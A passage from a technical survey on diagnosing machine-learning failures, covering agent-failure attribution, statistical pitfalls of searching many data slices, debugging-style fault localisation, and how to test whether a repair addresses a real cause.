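| GPT-4o reads the log step by step and knows the right answer | 25.5% | 7.0% | 19.7% |
| FAMAS with Ochiai as its score | 19.8% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% |

On short logs of at most about ten steps, FAMAS is only slightly better than guessing and slightly worse than GPT-4o. Its advantage comes from the long logs. Tarantula did worst of the formulas, with four correct actions out of 184, mainly because it needs at least one successful run for comparison.

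FAMAS assumes that the action responsible for a failure, and the state it leads to, recur when the agents repeat the task. Suppose ten of the 21 runs fail, and the original failure came from a mistake that no other run contains. That mistake's Kulczynski2 score is ½ × (1/10 + 1/1) = 0.55. A harmless planning step that occurs in all 21 runs scores ½ × (10/10 + 10/21) = 0.74, so it would rank higher unless the other factors reversed the order. FAMAS is therefore better suited to recurring mistakes than to rare ones.

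The method is also slow. One diagnosis took an average of 105 minutes, and up to 248 minutes for the more complex systems. Using fewer reruns would save much of that time and reduce accuracy only modestly. With five reruns, the method still found an average of 46 responsible actions, compared with 54 with 20 reruns.

### Later results on agent failures

Newer methods find more of the responsible actions without rerunning the failed task. DuoTrace, Zhang and colleagues' method, learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It then selects the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, plus the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, and passes these to a language model for a decision. The best combination identified 50.0% of the responsible steps and 72.3% of the responsible agents in the 184 runs. On the 58 long logs, however, FAMAS found the most responsible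 steps, with 24 against 18 for the best DuoTrace combination.

Another approach is to change a suspected step and see whether the run then succeeds, much as mutation-based localisation does with lines of code. Xia and colleagues warn that the results can be unstable, because changing one step often changes later instructions, tool outputs and how the agents work together.

Chen and colleagues measured how much such reruns help on a new benchmark of 220 failures with complete logs. A language-model agent found 30.3% of the steps responsible for the failures by examining the logs, and 33.3% when it could also rerun the system from suspected steps. It found only 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, so having this information helped more than being able to rerun the system.

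## Chance findings when many slices are searched

Even if every verdict is right, the highest error rate measured on any slice is usually partly due to chance. Suppose that the document model fails on 14.1% of documents, as in the running example, but that no property affects the error rate. An engineer checks 1,000 slices, each with 40 different documents. A typical slice contains five or six failures, but in just over half of such searches the worst slice contains at least 14, which is an error rate of 35% and a lift of 2.5. Scans, a real cause of failure in the running example, have a lift of only 1.85. The expected error rate on new documents from that worst slice would still be 14.1%.

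Real searches cover far more slices. A table with 40 yes/no properties yields 40 single properties, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, for a total of 10,700 combinations. A slice passes a significance test at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If there were no real differences and the tests were exact, about 535 of the 10,700 combinations would still pass. Adding a second column for the absence of each property would raise the total to 82,240 combinations and the number of false alarms to about 4,100.

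Chance also exaggerates the error rates of slices where the model really does fail more often. A high measured rate can come from a strong cause, bad luck or both, so the slices with the highest measured rates tend to have lower rates on new data.

### Why a programmer is less exposed

Debugging tools test even more candidates. Liblit, Naik and colleagues recorded predicates in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005). These are yes/no statements about a run, such as "this function returned a negative number". Often 98% or 99% of them predicted nothing. The method kept a predicate only if failure was more likely when it was true than when a run merely reached the line where it was checked, with the 95% confidence interval for the increase entirely above zero. For the music player Rhythmbox, this filter reduced 857,384 predicates to 537. A second step, which repeatedly took the best predicate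 and discarded the runs in which it was true, left 15.

The filter doesn't adjust for the number of predicates. If all 857,384 had varied freely without any link to failure, about 2.5%, or 21,000, would have passed. Far fewer did, partly because many conditions in a program never vary, and such predicates can't score above zero. Liblit and colleagues also had plenty of data, because they ran each program on about 32,000 random inputs.

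A programmer can also check a suspected cause directly, by reading the code or rerunning the program with one thing changed. Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020), in *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, automated the reruns for programs that fail only some of the time. In the database connector Npgsql, 14 predicates were true in all 50 failed runs and in none of the 50 successful ones, but only three belonged to the chain of causes. The others were symptoms of the failure or coincided with it. The tool forced selected predicates back to their normal values, for example by delaying one thread, and observed whether the program still failed. It identified the three in five rounds.

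A programmer can check a false lead by reading some code and rerunning the program a few times. With a slice, there is no line of code to read, and an engineer usually can't shorten a long document without changing much else about it. The evidence therefore has to come from statistics, at least at first.

### Minimum sizes and error estimates

The simplest safeguard is a minimum slice size. If the 1,000 slices with no real effect had 200 documents each, the worst would typically have an error rate of about 22% instead of 35%. A minimum size reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

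Slice size also affects how reliable the tests are. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that tests based on the normal distribution were badly calibrated for very small subgroups and became more accurate at about 200 members. In the running example, four of the seven slices are smaller than that.

DivExplorer, which lists every slice above a minimum size, also estimates how uncertain each error rate is. It starts from the assumption that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After f failures and s passes, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a Beta distribution with:

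- mean = (f + 1) / (f + s + 2)
- variance = (f + 1)(s + 1) / ((f + s + 2)² × (f + s + 3))

For {L, T, S}, with 24 failures in 40 documents, the mean is 25/42 = 0.595 and the standard deviation is 0.075. For the whole dataset, the mean is 0.142 and the standard deviation is 0.011. DivExplorer then divides the difference between the two means by the square root of the sum of the variances. The result, t, is 6.0, far above the usual cut-off of about 2.

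The calculation treats each slice as if it were the only one examined. A slice with 14 failures in 40, which arose by chance in the search of 1,000 slices, has a t of 2.9 and would also pass. In the COMPAS data, Pastor and colleagues report a t of 7.1 for the group with the highest false-positive rate. The t is only 2.8 for the corrective effect of having no prior offences among African-American men, so chance is a more plausible explanation for that effect.

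In another respect, the calculation is too cautious, because it compares a slice with a dataset that includes the slice. For the 260 scans, t is 4.2. An ordinary test of two proportions, which compares the scans with the other 740 documents, gives 6.5.

### Allowing for the number of slices

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) reports simulations that test a computer model separately in different regions of its input space. Without the correction, the probability of at least one false alarm rose from 8.7% to 24.2% as the number of regions grew. With the correction, it stayed between about 4% and 6%.

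Testing 10,700 combinations raises the cut-off for t from about 2 to 4.6. The t value for scans would then be below the cut-off under DivExplorer's calculation, but above it when scans are compared with the other documents.

Bonferroni counts every combination as a separate test, even if two of them match the same documents. A permutation test can take such overlaps into account by keeping each document's properties together:

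1. Leave the property columns as they are and shuffle the verdicts among the test cases.
2. Calculate the gap for every slice, meaning the error rate inside the slice minus the rate outside it, and note the largest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report a slice only if its real gap is larger than the largest gap in at least 95% of the shuffled tables.

Small slices can dominate this test. A chance slice of 40 documents with 14 failures has a gap of 22 percentage points, while the gap for scans is 16. Yet the evidence for scans is much stronger. Dividing each gap by its standard error avoids the problem. The test also assumes that, if the properties had no effect, any verdict could belong to any test case. This is doubtful if, for instance, the data contain ten questions about each document.

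Procedures such as the Bonferroni correction limit the probability of even one false report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported, to a chosen level q. Each of the L slices tested has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position r at which the p-value is at most q × r/L, and reports the first r slices. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.6, and q is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four slices pass, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or dependent in suitable ways, and overlapping slices may not meet that condition.

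### Testing on separate data

An engineer can also search one half of the data and test the results on the other. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) describes Webb's version, in which only rules that pass an uncorrected test on the first half are tested on the second, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of rules that passed. If 10,700 combinations were tested at the 5% level and none had a real effect, about 535 would pass the first test, and the correction would be for that many tests instead of 10,700.

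Splitting the data takes less computation than permutation testing, but each part contains only about half the cases that match a given rule. Some true rules therefore go undetected, and the result depends on the particular split.

The second half also gives a fairer estimate of a slice's error rate because it was not used to choose the slice. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) likewise treats finding a subgroup in a clinical trial and reporting its effect as different statistical problems. A flexible search is acceptable if the reported effect is corrected for it.

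### Comparing real properties with shuffled ones

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine shuffling with a holdout set in a procedure called JANUS. It starts from a list of yes/no properties that the auditor fixes before looking at the errors, and has four steps:

1. Split the examples into a discovery half and a holdout half.
2. On the discovery half, create decoys. A decoy is a copy of a randomly chosen property whose yes and no labels JANUS has shuffled among the examples, so any link with the errors is accidental.
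3. Choose the smallest gap τ for which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%. Gaps count in either direction, so a property can also go with fewer errors.
4. On the holdout half, confirm a selected property only if the gap has the same direction and is at least ten points, with enough examples on both sides.

If R of the L real properties and D of the K decoys have a gap of at least τ, the estimate in step 3 is:

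- estimated false share = (L/K) × D / R

For example, with ten properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass together if at most 12 decoys reach the same gap, because 10/200 × 12/6 = 0.10.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on questions with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, had to find a project's renewal code in a document with linked tables. In the easy version, one table led from the project to the code. In the hard one, the path went from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model got 102 of 160 questions right, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

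| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap, discovery | Gap, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long lookup chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| long chain, indirect question, confusing names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| long chain, confusing names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| long chain, run-on formatting | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
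| needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The three largest gaps shrank on the holdout half and the three smallest grew, which is typical when chance contributes to a ranking. Five of the six patterns include the long chain. Adding confusing names or run-on formatting to the chain doesn't raise the error rate above 65%, so these combinations pass only because they contain the chain. JANUS checks whether a pattern is likely to be accidental, but the auditor has to notice that several patterns describe the same weakness.

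JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, where answers require facts from several paragraphs, the model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly, and none of seven properties passed the discovery step. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, it answered 56 of 115 correctly, and none of 41 properties passed. SliceLine, which ranks slices by a score for error and size, still returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. The slice with the 93% error rate combined a short context, a large overlap between question and context, and few names and similar phrases. SliceLine searched combinations that JANUS did not test, so the experiment doesn't prove that these slices were accidental.

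In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least ten points on the discovery half. Only one, with a gap of −36 points, exceeded the level that 95% of decoys stayed below. Its p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 34 tests, and its gap was only −5 points on the holdout half.

### False reports and missed slices

Standard tests did at least as well as decoys. With the same data and holdout rule, Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10 confirmed the same six patterns as the decoys and none on the public benchmarks. It confirmed two patterns at q = 0.05, and the permutation test based on the largest gap confirmed three.

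To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every finding was false. The table gives the probability of at least one finding:

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | after holdout | JANUS, discovery | after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup questions | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

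The high rate on LongBench v2 comes largely from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes if no decoy has an equal or larger gap. If none of the gaps reflects a real difference, the largest of the 141 belongs to one of the 41 properties about 29% of the time (41/141). The measured rate is somewhat lower, probably because many of the properties overlap. With 1,000 decoys, the rate fell to 9.8% on the discovery half and 3.7% after the holdout check, still above the rates for Benjamini–Hochberg.

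The opposite mistake was far more common. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real property, which half of the examples had. The error rate was 40% without it and higher with it. JANUS confirmed the property this often:

| Audit size | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup questions | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
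| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The lookup questions had a gap of 57.5 points, so success there is little evidence that the search can find weaker causes. The search found nothing on the public benchmarks, but they could still have gaps that an engineer would want to know about.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) reports the same ambiguity in audits of simulated medical risk models. Error rates differed by an average of 11.3 points between age groups, but the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest group had so few patients that an audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to each measured one, so readers can distinguish a small gap from a lack of data.

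### How many test cases a ten-point gap needs

A stricter cut-off reduces false reports but misses more real slices. Only more data, or fewer candidates, can improve both. Roy and colleagues use a standard formula for the smallest detectable gap between two groups of n cases each:

- gap = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the typical error rate, z₁ depends on the strictness of the test, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. Solving for n with p = 30% and a gap of ten points gives:

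| Correction | z₁ | Test cases in each group |
|---|---|---|
| none, one slice chosen in advance | 1.96 | 330 |
| for 535 slices that passed a first test | 3.91 | 950 |
| for all 10,700 slices | 4.58 | 1,230 |

The 950 cases are for the holdout half alone, so testing on separate data doesn't save any labelling here. If the rest of the dataset is much larger than the slice, the slice needs only about half as many cases.

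By the same reasoning, a slice of 40 documents in the running example would need a gap of about 16 points to be detected if the engineer had chosen it in advance, and about 30 points if it was one of 10,700 slices searched. {L, T, S} has a gap of 48 points, so it would be easy to detect either way. An engineer who tests only ten plausible causes named beforehand can detect weaker effects than one who searches every combination.

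JANUS can't reliably report a true gap of ten points, however large the sample, because its holdout rule requires a measured gap of at least ten points and the measured gap falls below the true gap about half the time. Lowering the minimum to five points would help. The holdout check would then need about 280 examples, by the approximation of Repantis and colleagues, if half of them had the property and the error rate without it was 40%. It would need about 1,840 if only 4% had the property.

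### Validation in SubROC and in a chest X-ray study

SubROC, which searches for subgroups that a model ranks badly, uses separate data for the search and the significance test. For each subgroup, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the validation data with the same size and balance of positive and negative cases. The p-value is the share of these subsets with a score at least as extreme as the subgroup's. SubROC then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the subgroups overlap.

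The filter removed most of the small subgroups that ranked highest when the score ignored size and balance. Siegl and colleagues tested the five subgroups with the worst ROC AUC on each of five datasets, and only one of the 25 passed. When the score also favoured large and balanced subgroups, 99 of the top 100 passed on the largest dataset, but none of 41 passed on the smallest, which had 690 rows. The filter discarded almost all subgroups on datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows available for the search.

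This test is slightly too lenient. If none of the 1,000 random subsets is as extreme as the subgroup, the p-value is 0, but 1,000 draws can't rule out such a result arising by chance. Repantis and colleagues avoid this in their permutation test by adding 1 to both the count and the total.

A larger dataset allows stronger checks. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts. They used a simplified version of Domino to find 15 subgroups in another 22,263 images. They then assigned 22,281 test images to these subgroups and compared each subgroup with all the other test images, using a Bonferroni correction.

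Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 subgroups and ranged from 61% to 92%. It also differed significantly in eight of 17 groups based on metadata such as age, sex and camera position, but over a narrower range, from 80% to about 95%. As a further check, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the images, a vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common in images of enlarged hearts. The method separated all four combinations of the marks, though the researchers had designed the marks to have a strong effect.

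A subgroup can be statistically significant without being informative. In the subgroup with 61% accuracy, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but recognised only 2% of normal ones. The clustering used the model's predictions, and the model called almost all the images in this subgroup positive. The subgroup's accuracy is therefore essentially the share of those positive predictions that were right, and it doesn't identify a type of patient or image on which the model fails.

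## Overlapping causes of failure, and what a repair shows

A slice can have a high error rate merely because it shares inputs with another slice that has one. In the running example, the model fails on 36% of long scans, compared with 26.2% of all scans and 24.7% of all long documents. Of the 100 long scans, 40 also contain tables, and these account for 24 of the 36 failures. The model fails on 12 of the other 60, or 20%, which is also its error rate on short scans without tables. The higher error rate on long scans is therefore not evidence that length makes scans harder to read.

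{L, T, S} has the highest lift of all, and its 60% error rate might suggest a third cause that appears only when all three properties meet. To check this, an engineer can calculate the rate that two independent causes would produce. A document without either cause passes 95% of the time. Long documents with tables that are not scans pass 50% of the time, so 0.50/0.95 = 0.526 of them escape the effect of the table. For scans, the figure is 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. A document with both causes should then pass with probability 0.95 × 0.526 × 0.842 = 0.421, which gives an error rate of 58%, or 23 failures in 40 documents. The model failed on 24, so there is no sign of a third cause. (Multiplying 0.50 by 0.80 gives exactly 60%, but it counts the background errors twice.)

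### Comparing a slice with its parts

Some tools compare a slice only with slices defined by some of the properties in its premise. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), for example, drops a slice if the model does better on it than on a slice with one property fewer. Long scans would pass this filter, because the model's error rate is higher on them than on scans or on long documents. The engineer can see the overlap only by also splitting the slice by properties that its premise leaves out.

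The complete version of this comparison adds one property at a time and keeps the other two fixed:

| Other properties present | Adding L | Adding T | Adding S |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% | 5% → 20% |
| L | | 5% → 50% | 5% → 20% |
| T | 5% → 50% | | 5% → 20% |
| S | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | |
| the other two | 20% → 60% | 20% → 60% | 50% → 60% |

Length and tables raise the error rate only when they occur together, while scanning raises it in every row. Splitting the documents into groups this way separates the two causes correctly, but the groups soon become too small. The error rate measured on the 60 long scans without tables has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Ten yes/no properties would split the 1,000 documents into 1,024 groups, with an average of less than one document in each.

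### Dividing the divergence among properties

In DivExplorer, Pastor and colleagues give a shorter summary by dividing a slice's divergence (its error rate minus the overall rate) among its properties. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the members of a team. Each property's share is the average change in divergence from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the properties.

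For long scans, adding L first raises the divergence by 10.6 points, and adding it after S raises it by 9.8. The contribution of L is the average, 10.2 points. The same calculation for every slice with more than one property gives:

| Slice | Divergence | From L | From T | From S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {L, T} | 39.2 | 17.5 | 21.7 | |
| {L, S} | 21.9 | 10.2 | | 11.7 |
| {T, S} | 21.9 | | 12.3 | 9.6 |
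| {L, T, S} | 45.9 | 17.2 | 19.4 | 9.3 |

In {L, T, S}, the shares are reasonable. But L gets almost half of the divergence of long scans, and in {T, S} the table gets more than the scan. The Shapley value uses only the properties in the premise, so L's share includes the failures that tables cause in long documents. The Shapley value therefore describes how the error rate changes as properties are added to a slice, which can differ from what causes the errors.

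Another weakness, which Pastor and colleagues point out, is that two columns that select exactly the same documents each get only half of the credit. If a second column duplicated S, scanning would appear as two contributions of 6.0 points instead of one of 12.1.

In the COMPAS slice with the highest false-positive rate, having more than three prior offences had the largest Shapley value, followed by being African-American, while being male contributed little.

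DivExplorer also calculates a "global divergence", which averages the effect of adding a property across all premises that it can join. In the running example, T comes first with 7.0 points, followed by L with 5.7 and S with 5.4. S has a larger individual divergence than L, but the global measure ranks L higher because it counts L's part in a combination. In the artificial dataset where errors depended on whether a, b and c were equal, the global measure also ranked these three attributes highest, although unrelated attributes had larger individual divergences.

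### Corrective items and pruning

Corrective items, the properties that bring a slice's error rate back towards the overall rate, show the overlap more directly. Adding "no table" to {L, S} lowers its divergence from 21.9 to 5.9 points. Pastor and colleagues call this 16.0-point drop the corrective factor. A factor this large suggests that the slice's divergence depends on tables, which aren't part of its premise.

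The factor can mislead when comparing slices. "No table" has a factor of 6.2 for scans and 5.6 for long documents, although tables explain all of the excess errors on long documents and only part of those on scans. This is because the factor measures distance from the overall error rate in either direction, and long documents without tables have an error rate below it. The error rates without tables, 20% for scans and 9.1% for long documents, are more informative.

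To shorten the list of slices, DivExplorer can remove any premise whose divergence changes by no more than a threshold ε when one of its properties is dropped. Among the seven premises made up of L, T and S, ε = 10 points removes {L, S}, {T, S} and {L, T, S}. That leaves both causes, {L, T} and S, along with L and T. Raising ε to 13 removes L but also removes the cause S. No threshold leaves only the two causes, because T has a larger divergence than S.

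### Choosing patterns that describe the errors together

Pruning compares a premise only with its own shorter versions. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) presents PREMISE, a method that scores a whole set of patterns at once. It uses the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

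Imagine sending the table to someone who already knows the verdicts. For each property, the sender has to specify which documents have it. There are C(1,000, 260) ways to choose the 260 scans, and identifying one of them takes log₂ C(1,000, 260) = 822 bits. If the sender specifies the scans among the failures and the passes separately, the cost is:

- log₂ C(141, 68) + log₂ C(859, 192) = 790 bits

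The saving is 31 bits before rounding. A property unrelated to failure would save only a few bits, and counting the bits needed to describe the pattern itself is meant to exclude such properties. For a pattern with several properties, the sender first specifies the documents that have all of them, then, for each property, the remaining documents that have it.

On the running example, the formulas give these costs for the data:

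| Patterns | Bits |
|---|---|
| none | 2,592 |
| L, T and S, each as its own pattern | 2,474 |
| {L, T} and S | 2,606 |

By this measure, PREMISE should return L, T and S separately and miss the combination that causes most of the failures. Including the bits needed to describe the patterns would not change this result, because there are few of them when there are only three properties. Sending the true pair of causes even takes more bits than using no patterns, because most long documents have no table, more than half of the documents with tables are not long, and the sender has to specify all of these again after sending the pair.

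This way of counting suits properties that usually occur together. Hedderich and colleagues designed PREMISE for text, where the properties are words. For models that answer questions about images, it found patterns such as "how" with "many", which suggests that the models have trouble counting. On artificial data with only a few real patterns, all of them known, other methods often returned thousands. For the document model, an engineer could add a column for "long with a table". That column would save 94 bits, almost twice as many as T, the best of the original three columns.

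### Sets of faults that explain every failure

Debugging tools have a stricter way to look for several causes at once. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2011), in *Simultaneous debugging of software faults*, look for sets of program components that together account for every failing run:

1. For each failing run, note that at least one of the components it executed must be faulty.
2. Find the sets of components that satisfy all of these conditions, and discard any set that contains a smaller one.
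3. Rank the remaining sets by their probability, given all passing and failing runs.

The third step allows for faults that don't always cause a failure. If a run executes m of the suspected components, the method assigns it the following probabilities:

- probability of passing = g^m
- probability of failing = 1 − g^m

The "goodness" g is the share of passing runs among all runs that execute at least one suspected component. A pass therefore makes a suspected component less likely to be faulty but does not clear it. In the Siemens programs, g ranged from 79% to 99%. Before any test, each component has a 1% probability of being faulty, so small sets of suspects start out more probable than large ones.

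Abreu and colleagues illustrate the method with seven components, three of which (1, 2 and 3) are faulty. Six of the 13 runs fail. Three sets satisfy all the conditions: {1} with a probability of 98%, {2, 3} with about 1% and {3, 6} with about 0.5%. The method therefore puts a real fault first, whereas Tarantula and Ochiai both rank a correct component first. The full answer, {1, 2, 3}, is missing because every failing run executes component 1, so the smaller set {1} explains them all. Further tests would eventually rule out the wrong sets, except for code that runs in every test.

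In simulations with five faults and g = 0.9, this method and the ranking formulas did about equally badly and needed many more runs. On real programs with several faults, the method did better than all the formulas.

The method finds no explanation when it is applied directly to the document model. The model fails on 20 documents that are not long, have no table and are not scans, so no set of these properties can account for those failures. Adding a "background" component that every document has does not help, because that component explains every failure by itself and step 2 then discards all larger sets.

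The probability step is more useful for models. An engineer could drop the requirement to cover every failure, always include the background, and estimate a separate g for each cause. The values are those calculated at the start: 0.95 for the background, 0.526 for {L, T} and 0.842 for S. Multiplying the values that apply to each document predicts 140 failures in total, against an actual 141.

The engineer would also have to treat combinations of features as suspects. If length and tables were separate causes, the 5% error rate for each alone would mean that neither has any effect. The model should then fail on about four of the 80 long, unscanned documents with tables, but it fails on 40.

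### Testing a cause by changing something

All of these methods analyse existing results, so they can't rule out that the failures are caused by an unrecorded property that tends to occur with the recorded ones. A programmer can go further by editing the suspected line and rerunning the tests. The two versions of the program differ only in that line, so if the failing tests now pass, the line contributed to the failures. An engineer working on a model has three substitutes for this check.

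**New inputs from the slice.** If the engineer collects 100 new long documents with tables, in the same mix as before, the model should fail on about 53 of them. That result would confirm that the slice was not a chance finding, but it wouldn't identify the cause. If most of the original documents came from one supplier that uses tiny print, most of the new ones probably will too, so the tiny print could still be causing the failures.

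To test whether the table is part of the cause, the engineer can replace it with sentences that state the same facts and keep the question the same. If it is, failures on the 120 documents in {L, T} should drop from 64 to about 12, and adding a table to each of the 160 documents that are only long should raise failures from 8 to about 80. The edits must keep the answer in the document and barely change its length, or something other than the table could change the number of failures.

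In the concept bottleneck models that Konforti and colleagues use, an edit can be exact because switching one predicted concept leaves the others unchanged.

Their bird classifier is also a real example of causes that combine. It recognises about 80% of landbirds photographed on water, so the background alone doesn't explain its errors. In one slice, it had also misclassified the landbirds as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% for those by a lake.

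An engineer can retrain the model with added examples from the slice and measure it again. This is the closest to a repair but the weakest test of a cause, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on every input, and the model learns anything the added examples have in common, including properties that nobody recorded.

### What an ideal repair would change

Suppose that a repair removes the effect of {L, T} completely and changes nothing else. The 80 long documents with tables that are not scans would then have the background error rate of 5%, and the 40 that are scans would have the 20% of other scans. The table compares this with an ideal repair of S:

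| Slice | Before | {L, T} repaired | S repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| all documents | 14.1% | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| {L, T} | 53.3% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| S | 26.2% | 20.0% | 11.9% |
| {L, S} | 36.0% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| {T, S} | 36.0% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| {L, T, S} | 60.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |

Repairing {L, T} lowers the number of failures from 141 to 89. The slice had 64 failures, but the repair removes only 52 because the other 12 come from scanning and background errors. The failure rate on long scans also falls from 36% to 20%, although the repair did not target scans. An improvement in a slice is therefore poor evidence that its premise describes a cause.

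The pattern of error rates across slices is more informative. If {L, T} is a real cause, repairing it should bring all scans to the same error rate, whether or not they are long or contain tables. An engineer can write down such predictions before retraining and check them on new data. Error rates are better for this check than lift, because the lift of S would rise from 1.85 to 2.25 after the repair even though the model would fail on fewer scans.

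### Measured repairs

Chen, Zhao and Xu tested directly whether repairing one slice affects others. They chose white, sitting teddy bears, on which an image classifier was right only half the time, and trained it further on 20 matching images. Chen, Zhao and Xu then measured its accuracy on three kinds of data:

| Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| the repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| slices that share a property with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
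| slices that share none | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Chen, Zhao and Xu conclude that slices with different descriptions are not necessarily distinct bugs. The small gain on related slices fits that view, but some of it may come from images of white, sitting teddy bears that also belong to those slices. They attribute the loss on unrelated slices, which is larger than the gain, to overfitting to the 20 images. The experiment covers only one slice, and its accuracy figures could come from as few as 16 matching images, with eight correct before the repair and 14 after.

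In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine controlled edits with retraining. They look for properties that are both rare and linked to low accuracy, then edit training images to add them, for example by giving a black-haired person red hair. After a vision-language model checks that each edit worked and that the label is still correct, they retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

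In one of their comparisons, which used a CLIP-based classifier that detects lipstick, yellow and red hair were both rare, but only yellow hair was associated with low accuracy. Adding images with yellow hair raised accuracy on that slice by 5.14 points, while adding images with red hair lowered accuracy on people with red hair by 0.81 points. More examples of a rare group don't necessarily help, and the diagnosis was useful for choosing which examples to add.

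Another comparison shows the effect of overlapping weaknesses. A different classifier for the same task had low accuracy on images with any of ten rare properties. Adding 10,000 images of sad faces gave it the highest overall accuracy in that comparison, 91.76%, but its accuracy on sad faces was only 90.66%, and seven of the ten weaknesses remained. Xu and colleagues suggest that errors linked to hair colour persisted among the sad faces. When the added images combined sad expressions with red hair and brown skin, only four weaknesses remained.

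Some of the gains in *SafeFix* may be partly due to chance, because Xu and colleagues used the same validation images to find the weaknesses and to measure the repair. Some slices were also small. For objects made of fabric, accuracy rose from 65.85% to 75.61%, which is consistent with four more correct answers among 41 images.

A fairer test of a repair applies the same treatment to other data and compares the results. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on a model that finds names in text, in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*. Further training on examples that matched PREMISE's error patterns improved the model significantly more than further training on a random subset.

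Rao, Han and Huang (2026) include a similar control in *AIA2*. Their method groups training texts by meaning and by the classifier's predictions. Where a group has unusually few examples of some label, a language model writes more, based on the examples that are hardest for the classifier. The classifier then trains again, and the process repeats.

On five datasets, this repair raised the worst subgroup's score by 0.3 to 1.5 points over the best competing method. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.9 points. When Rao and colleagues replaced the groups with random ones of the same size, the worst subgroup's score fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points, so the choice of groups seems to matter. On a dataset of business reviews, only 16 of the 39 combinations of company and star rating they examined had both a smaller shortage of examples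 and better accuracy after the repair.

A repair also has to be measured on the slice it targets. *GH-ESD* found that a detector missed bicycles partly hidden behind people, and gave images with such bicycles more weight in further training. Bicycle detection improved significantly, but the reported figures cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the partly hidden ones.

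A failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong, either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared repairs that used automatically found group labels with repairs that used the true ones. In one test on Squares, a simple dataset, the automatic labels were almost perfect but led to a much smaller improvement than the true labels did. The study gives a flawed procedure for choosing among the retrained models as the most likely explanation. An engineer whose repair fails should therefore test the repair method on a slice where the cause of failure is known, for example because it was planted, before rejecting the diagnosis.
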